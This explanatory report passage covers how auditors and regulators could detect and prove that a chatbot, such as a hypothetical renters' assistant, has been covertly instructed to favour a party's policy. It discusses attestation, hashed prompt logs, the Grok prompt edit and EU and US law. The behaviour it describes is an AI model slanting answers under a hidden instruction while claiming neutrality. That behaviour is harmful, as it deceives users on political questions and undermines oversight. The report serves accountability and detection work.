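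These tests work best for checking whether a host is supplying the model it advertises. With a finished chatbot, the hidden system prompt alone would make the answers differ. The tests would detect that difference but not its cause, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that the deployer was using another model.

The answers may also contain clues about who runs the model. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses tiny numerical differences to identify the software and hardware behind an API, with 76–80% accuracy in many configurations when the model's word choice is partly random. That could help an investigator narrow the list of possible hosts, but many companies use the same chips and software, so it wouldn't reveal which one has the logs.

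### From a configuration to a patron

Suppose the advice organisation hands over its system prompt, documents and edit history, which show that its director wrote the instruction to favour the rent cap. Party A funded the organisation and gained from the instruction, but neither fact shows that Party A asked for it. The director might support the cap personally, and the party might have paid only for legal advice. To connect Party A to the instruction, an investigator needs evidence of what the party requested, what it paid for and what it knew.

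A contract could settle the matter if it required the assistant to promote the cap. Bank records could show that Party A paid the organisation, though a payment labelled "digital services" wouldn't show what the party bought. Emails and dates can supply some of the missing evidence. If a party official sent the director a paragraph about the cap on Monday and the same wording appeared in the system prompt on Wednesday, the party's involvement would be hard to dispute. If the instruction was already there a year before the party's first payment, the director probably wrote it independently, although the party might later have paid to keep it.

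The Grok incident was never publicly traced this far. Platformer observed that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, often shared claims about violence against white South Africans, so the altered prompt matched his interests. But an employee could have written it either to please him or to embarrass him. Fortune (2025) asked xAI who had the authority to direct Grok to accept the claim and received no immediate answer. Fortune reported that after the February edit to Grok's prompt, xAI had at least said the employee responsible used to work at OpenAI, but that too was the company's own account.

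A witness can identify who is behind slanted content when the content alone can't. In early 2025, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) relaunched its rapid-response work under the name @FactPostNews. It designed the account to look like an independent news aggregator, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Inside the Dems’ Secret Strategy to Flood the Internet* (2026). A DNC official told Semafor that the people running some other accounts "wouldn't even realize" they were spreading the party's messages. The posts could have shown that their author favoured Democrats, as millions of unpaid supporters do, but the official could say who was behind them. Slanted chatbot answers present the same evidence problem as these social media posts.

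Witnesses can be wrong or have their own motives. A web contractor who says that Party A ordered the instruction might be in a dispute over an unpaid bill, and a party official who denies it has an obvious reason to. An investigator would also want the contractor's messages, with dates that match the edits to the system prompt.

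## Disclosure, technical proof and legal access

An outside auditor can't obtain the system prompt of the renters' assistant, its edit history or Party A's emails on their own. The deployer can choose to publish some of this evidence, and special hardware can prove which software is running. Otherwise, an authority has to compel someone to hand over the evidence.

### What a deployer can publish

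The organisation behind the renters' assistant could publish its full system prompt, name its funder and keep a dated list of changes. Even one sentence on the front page would help if it told renters that Party A funds the service and that the service favours a rent cap. Three American digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), report that 89% of participants in a 2026 study by Anna Neumann and colleagues supported some level of prompt disclosure.

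A published prompt may not be the one in use, sometimes for innocent reasons. The page may be out of date, or the deployer may use different prompts for its app and its website. Software often assembles the real prompt from a template, adding the date, the user's location or notes from earlier conversations. A dishonest deployer could publish everything except one paragraph. xAI once quoted an instruction to Grok that was missing from its published prompt history. Even a complete prompt would not show the document collection, the filters or any fine-tuning.

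A deployer can make its change log harder to falsify with *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly write a second file with the same hash. If each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, altering an old entry changes the hash of every later entry. Anyone who saved a recent hash can detect the change.

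The organisation could publish only the hashes and keep the prompt private until an auditor asks for it. It should add random characters to the prompt before hashing it, or outsiders could guess likely wordings and test them against the hash. The log would prove that the organisation had not rewritten its history, but not that the assistant had ever run the logged prompt.

### Attestation, step by step

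*Attestation* is cryptographic proof that a stated model and configuration produced an answer. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what runs inside. It could work like this:

1. An auditor reviews the model, prompt, settings and code, and publishes an approved record containing a hash of each.
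2. When the deployment starts, the protected hardware hashes what it loads. These hashes are the *measurement*.
3. A verifier, such as a program in the renter's browser, sends the deployment a new random number.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the number with a secret key. The number prevents the deployer from reusing an old report.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the approved record.
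6. If they match, the verifier opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so the answers come from the software it has just checked.

Camargo writes the signed report as:

R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

H means "hash of", and K is the signing key. The report covers the model's weights (θ), any rules that steer or filter the output (I), the settings for choosing words (S), the code that serves the model (C) and the time (t). It has no separate entry for the system prompt, so if the software loads the prompt from another file, the organisation could add its paragraph about the rent cap without changing any of these hashes. Camargo also proposes a *deployment manifest*, which adds hashes of the prompt, the retrieval setup and any changes to activations.

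Attestation can distinguish retraining from a steering rule even when both produce identical answers. A retrained model has different weights from the original, and a steering rule has its own hash, so the attestation reports differ. The table shows an invented result for the renters' assistant, with the hashes shortened to four characters.

| Part | Approved record | Live report | What a match would leave open |
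|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 7c1e | 7c1e | Whether training gave the model a lean |
| System prompt | a94f | 03bd | Whether the approved wording is fair |
| Document collection | 5d20 | 5d20 | Whether it leaves out one side |
| Serving code | e866 | e866 | Whether other software changes the answer later |

The live prompt differs from the approved one. The organisation may have added an instruction or corrected a spelling mistake, and the auditor needs the new text to find out which.

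Retrieved sources need a separate check because they can change even when the software doesn't. The hardware can hash a fixed folder of documents, but if the assistant searches the web, the hardware's report can cover only the search settings. To show what text the model received, the deployment would also have to record and sign the passages retrieved for each answer.

The organisation's own server can also filter or add to an answer after the attested step. To detect this, software in the protected area could sign each answer, and the renter's browser could check the displayed text against the signature.

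Attestation also does not make the approved configuration fair. If the auditor approves a biased prompt, the hardware will confirm that the biased prompt is running. A government could require every chatbot to praise its housing policy and use attestation to check that they do. Camargo therefore treats attestation as an addition to institutional oversight, not a replacement.

Camargo's paper is conceptual, but companies already use the underlying technology. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes measurements of the server software in a public log, and the phone sends requests only to servers whose attested software is in that log. Apple built the system to protect privacy, so it isn't evidence that anyone attests political configurations. The technology appears to reduce speed only modestly. In benchmarks, the protected mode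 of Nvidia's H100 processors has typically slowed language models by less than 10%.

Hardware attestation is a weaker guarantee when the deployer under suspicion owns the machine. In 2025, researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract signing keys from recent server chips using equipment costing under $1,000. A deployer with such a key could sign false reports. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so an attested deployment is more credible on a cloud host's computers than in the deployer's own office.

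More simply, an upstream provider could attach a signed receipt to each answer, naming the model and giving a hash of the system prompt it received. Users would have to trust the provider instead of a chip. The receipt would still not show anything the deployer's server changed afterwards. A deployer with a hidden instruction also has little reason to offer either kind of proof.

### Powers under EU law

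The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" differently from the AI industry. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, an AI system's provider is whoever puts it on the market under their own name. The advice organisation would therefore be the provider of the renters' assistant, while the company that made the model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

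The Act's powers over general-purpose models apply only to the upstream provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand documents and other information from that company. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets it evaluate the model through an API or by examining source code. That power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Commission may use these powers to check the provider's own compliance or to investigate systemic risks from the most powerful models. One customer's hidden instruction about rent caps will seldom be relevant to either purpose.

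The rules for *high-risk* systems, which cover AI intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, would apply to the deployer. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes among its examples a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters to support a candidate or policy. It also classes a neutral tool that matches voters with parties as high-risk, because the tool's recommendations can steer voters. A politically neutral chatbot that gives polling times for an election authority is exempt. So is software that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver, since voters don't deal with it directly.

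These examples accompany draft guidelines that the Commission plans to finalise by the end of 2026. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), by the European democracy group EPD, explains that a system must be "specifically intended" to affect voters' choices or turnout in order to count. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, and it doesn't matter whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group deploys the system. A general-purpose chatbot may also count if nothing stops it from giving voting advice, but EPD complains that the draft doesn't state this clearly.

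The high-risk duties for these systems have been delayed until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. National authorities will then have full access to a system's documentation and development data under the European Commission's *Article 74*. They can demand source code if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. The article doesn't mention system prompts, though a deployer would struggle to document its product's purpose without including the prompt that sets it.

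Which authority investigates depends on who built the product. The European Commission's *Article 75* generally gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility when one company makes both the model and the product, as xAI does with Grok, or when the product is part of a very large platform. A national authority that suspects such a product can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait up to four months to learn whether it will, which could be too late for an election. If a high-risk product uses another company's model and a national authority can't get the information it needs about that model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what the Office considers relevant within 30 days.

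Other parts of the Act already apply, but they are poorly suited to covert steering. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulative or deceptive techniques only when they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Camargo points out that steering is hard to fit into such a test because it can have a tiny effect on each user but a large one in total. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission, deployers must also label AI-written text published on matters of public interest if nobody reviewed it or took editorial control. A deployer can meet both duties without naming a patron or mentioning a political instruction.

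The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo yearly independent audits. They must also give approved researchers access to internal data for studying risks to society, including risks to elections. A researcher could use this access to study how a social network promoted a slanted chatbot, but not to obtain internal data from a small organisation running its own website.

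Since October 2025, the EU's regulation on political advertising has required political advertisements to carry a label identifying their sponsor, and authorities can demand information from the sponsor as well as from the companies involved. The AI Act's election rules apply alongside this regulation, as the European Commission's *Recital 62* makes clear. The advertising regulation covers messages from or on behalf of political actors, and messages designed to influence votes or legislation. It is less clear whether two sentences inside a chatbot's answer count as an advertisement, particularly if nobody paid for them.

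### Powers under US federal law

In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement on AI systems that secretly serve an ideological aim. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the existing ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. The FTC voted 2–0 to request comments, which it accepted until 31 July. It had not published a final version by early December.

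The proposal argues that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers and don't expect outputs "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives" (quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026). A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough.

Moriarty, who advised a previous FTC chair, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the legal theory is narrower than the rhetoric. Moriarty reads the proposal as covering claims made about a chatbot, not claims the chatbot makes, so a company may build a partisan chatbot if it doesn't promise a neutral one. However, the FTC finds an implied promise of neutrality in ordinary marketing. In an earlier case, International Harvester, it refused to treat mere silence as deception because that theory would have had almost no limits.

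A final statement wouldn't create new duties either, because policy statements lack the force of law. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case. According to ICLE, a research centre that favours light regulation, this requires a claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choice of product. The FTC can demand documents while it investigates, so a case against a commercial deployer could reveal its system prompt. But the FTC generally has no authority over genuine nonprofits, which may exclude many political patrons and some deployers.

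A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the AI models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that it lets vendors reveal ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt. The order's contract terms bind the vendor, so they don't obviously cover an instruction an agency adds itself. If officials had instructed America.gov to avoid questions that embarrassed the president, the order might not have helped anyone prove it.

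The table summarises whom each set of rules can reach.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Upstream provider | Deployer | Patron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | In force | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 | For information about its model | Yes | Only if it is also the deployer |
| AI Act, manipulation and transparency | In force, apart from a few later dates | For its own products | Yes | Only if it is also the deployer |
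| Digital Services Act, audits and researcher access | In force | If it runs a designated service | If it runs a designated service | No |
| EU political advertising regulation | In force | Not usually | If it publishes or helps produce the advertisement | Yes, as sponsor |
| FTC proposal | Not final; the ban on deception already applies | Yes | If it is a business | If it is a business taking part in the deception |
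| US executive order on purchasing | In force for federal contracts | If it is the vendor | If it is the vendor | No |

### Free expression, trade secrets and political control

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw its proposal. They argue that developers have no unaltered, purely factual model to return to, because making a model useful always involves human choices. US courts protect such choices when newspapers and social networks make them. The groups compare the proposal to a federal agency ordering newspapers to drop an undisclosed ideological aim or print a permanent disclaimer.

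ICLE makes a similar argument and adds that dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor. That works when the slant is obvious, but a renter who can't tell that the advice is slanted has no reason to switch.

FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment supporting closer attention to the problem, describes the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for legal, financial and medical guidance. This position is partly compatible with that of the FTC's critics, who accept that the FTC can punish a company for false claims about what its product does. They object to an agency judging whether the answers themselves are accurate or balanced.

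Disclosure rules face a weaker version of the same objection. American courts allow the government to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but are much more suspicious of compelled statements of belief. The FTC's proposed disclaimer would have a company announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy, a description few companies would accept. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think a requirement to publish system prompts is more likely to survive in court, since the text already exists and the company doesn't have to describe its values. Such a requirement would still miss a deployer that steers the model by choosing which documents to give it.

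Requiring deployers to name their patrons could harm dissident groups that need anonymous donors. The US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous election leaflets in 1995. A rule limited to large payments from parties, companies and governments would protect most of these donors, but it would also encourage patrons to pay through intermediaries.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, because an investigator can read a prompt without publishing it. The AI Act requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential and limits their access to source code. A company can also publish a hash of its prompt, which lets an auditor confirm that the prompt hasn't changed but doesn't reveal the wording to competitors. Because the public can't read the prompt, it has to trust the auditor, which is harder when the auditor works for a government with a stake in the finding.

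Governments can also use neutrality rules to impose their own views. The executive order on federal purchasing lists "critical race theory" and "systemic racism" among the ideas it objects to, and the FTC's proposal gives "equity" as an example of an aim that might distort a model's answers. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, Reuters, 2026) reports the FTC's warning that training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers could break the law. Critics of the proposal point out that a later FTC could apply the same reasoning to answers about climate science or vaccines.

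An agency that chooses which companies to investigate can put pressure on one side, even if, as the proposal's defenders could reply, a company only has to be honest about its aims, whatever they are. Officials would have less room to do this under a rule that required the same facts from every deployer, such as who funds it and what its political instructions are, than under one that relied on them to recognise ideology.

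### The powers available against the renters' assistant

Suppose the assistant operates in an EU country in December 2026, and an auditor has measured an excess lean of 1.1 points toward Party A. The auditor can't demand the prompt but can take the results to an authority.

The political advertising regulation is the most direct way to reach Party A. If the party paid the organisation to promote the cap, the authority could ask for the contract and treat the party as a sponsor that should have been named. If the party paid only for legal advice and the director added the instruction independently, the messages may have no outside sponsor. The authority would then have to decide whether the organisation itself was publishing political advertising.

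From December 2027, the authority could also treat the assistant as a high-risk system. The assistant fits the Commission's example of a chatbot that persuades voters to support a policy quite well. The organisation would answer that it gives legal advice, has no political role and isn't trying to influence any vote, especially if no election is near. The hidden instruction would be the best evidence of the organisation's intentions, but the authority may have to show that the assistant is high-risk before it can demand full access to the documentation containing it.

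If black-box tests show that a service calling itself neutral gives slanted answers, an authority would have a reason to investigate. Article 74 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's general law on product checks to AI systems, and that law lets authorities inspect premises unannounced and obtain products under a cover identity.

In the United States, the organisation's main legal weakness would be its front page, which promises an "independent and neutral" service. The FTC wouldn't need to infer that promise from general marketing, but it may have no authority over the organisation, which is a charity. A state attorney general is more likely to investigate, since attorneys general commonly supervise charities and enforce state consumer law. The federal purchasing order is irrelevant because the organisation sells nothing to the government.

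The evidence could be gone before any of these investigators asks for it, because the organisation can rewrite its prompt in a minute and the company that runs the model may no longer have a copy of the original. Before arguing over the assistant's legal category, an investigator should ask both to preserve every version of the prompt, the document collection and the messages with Party A.
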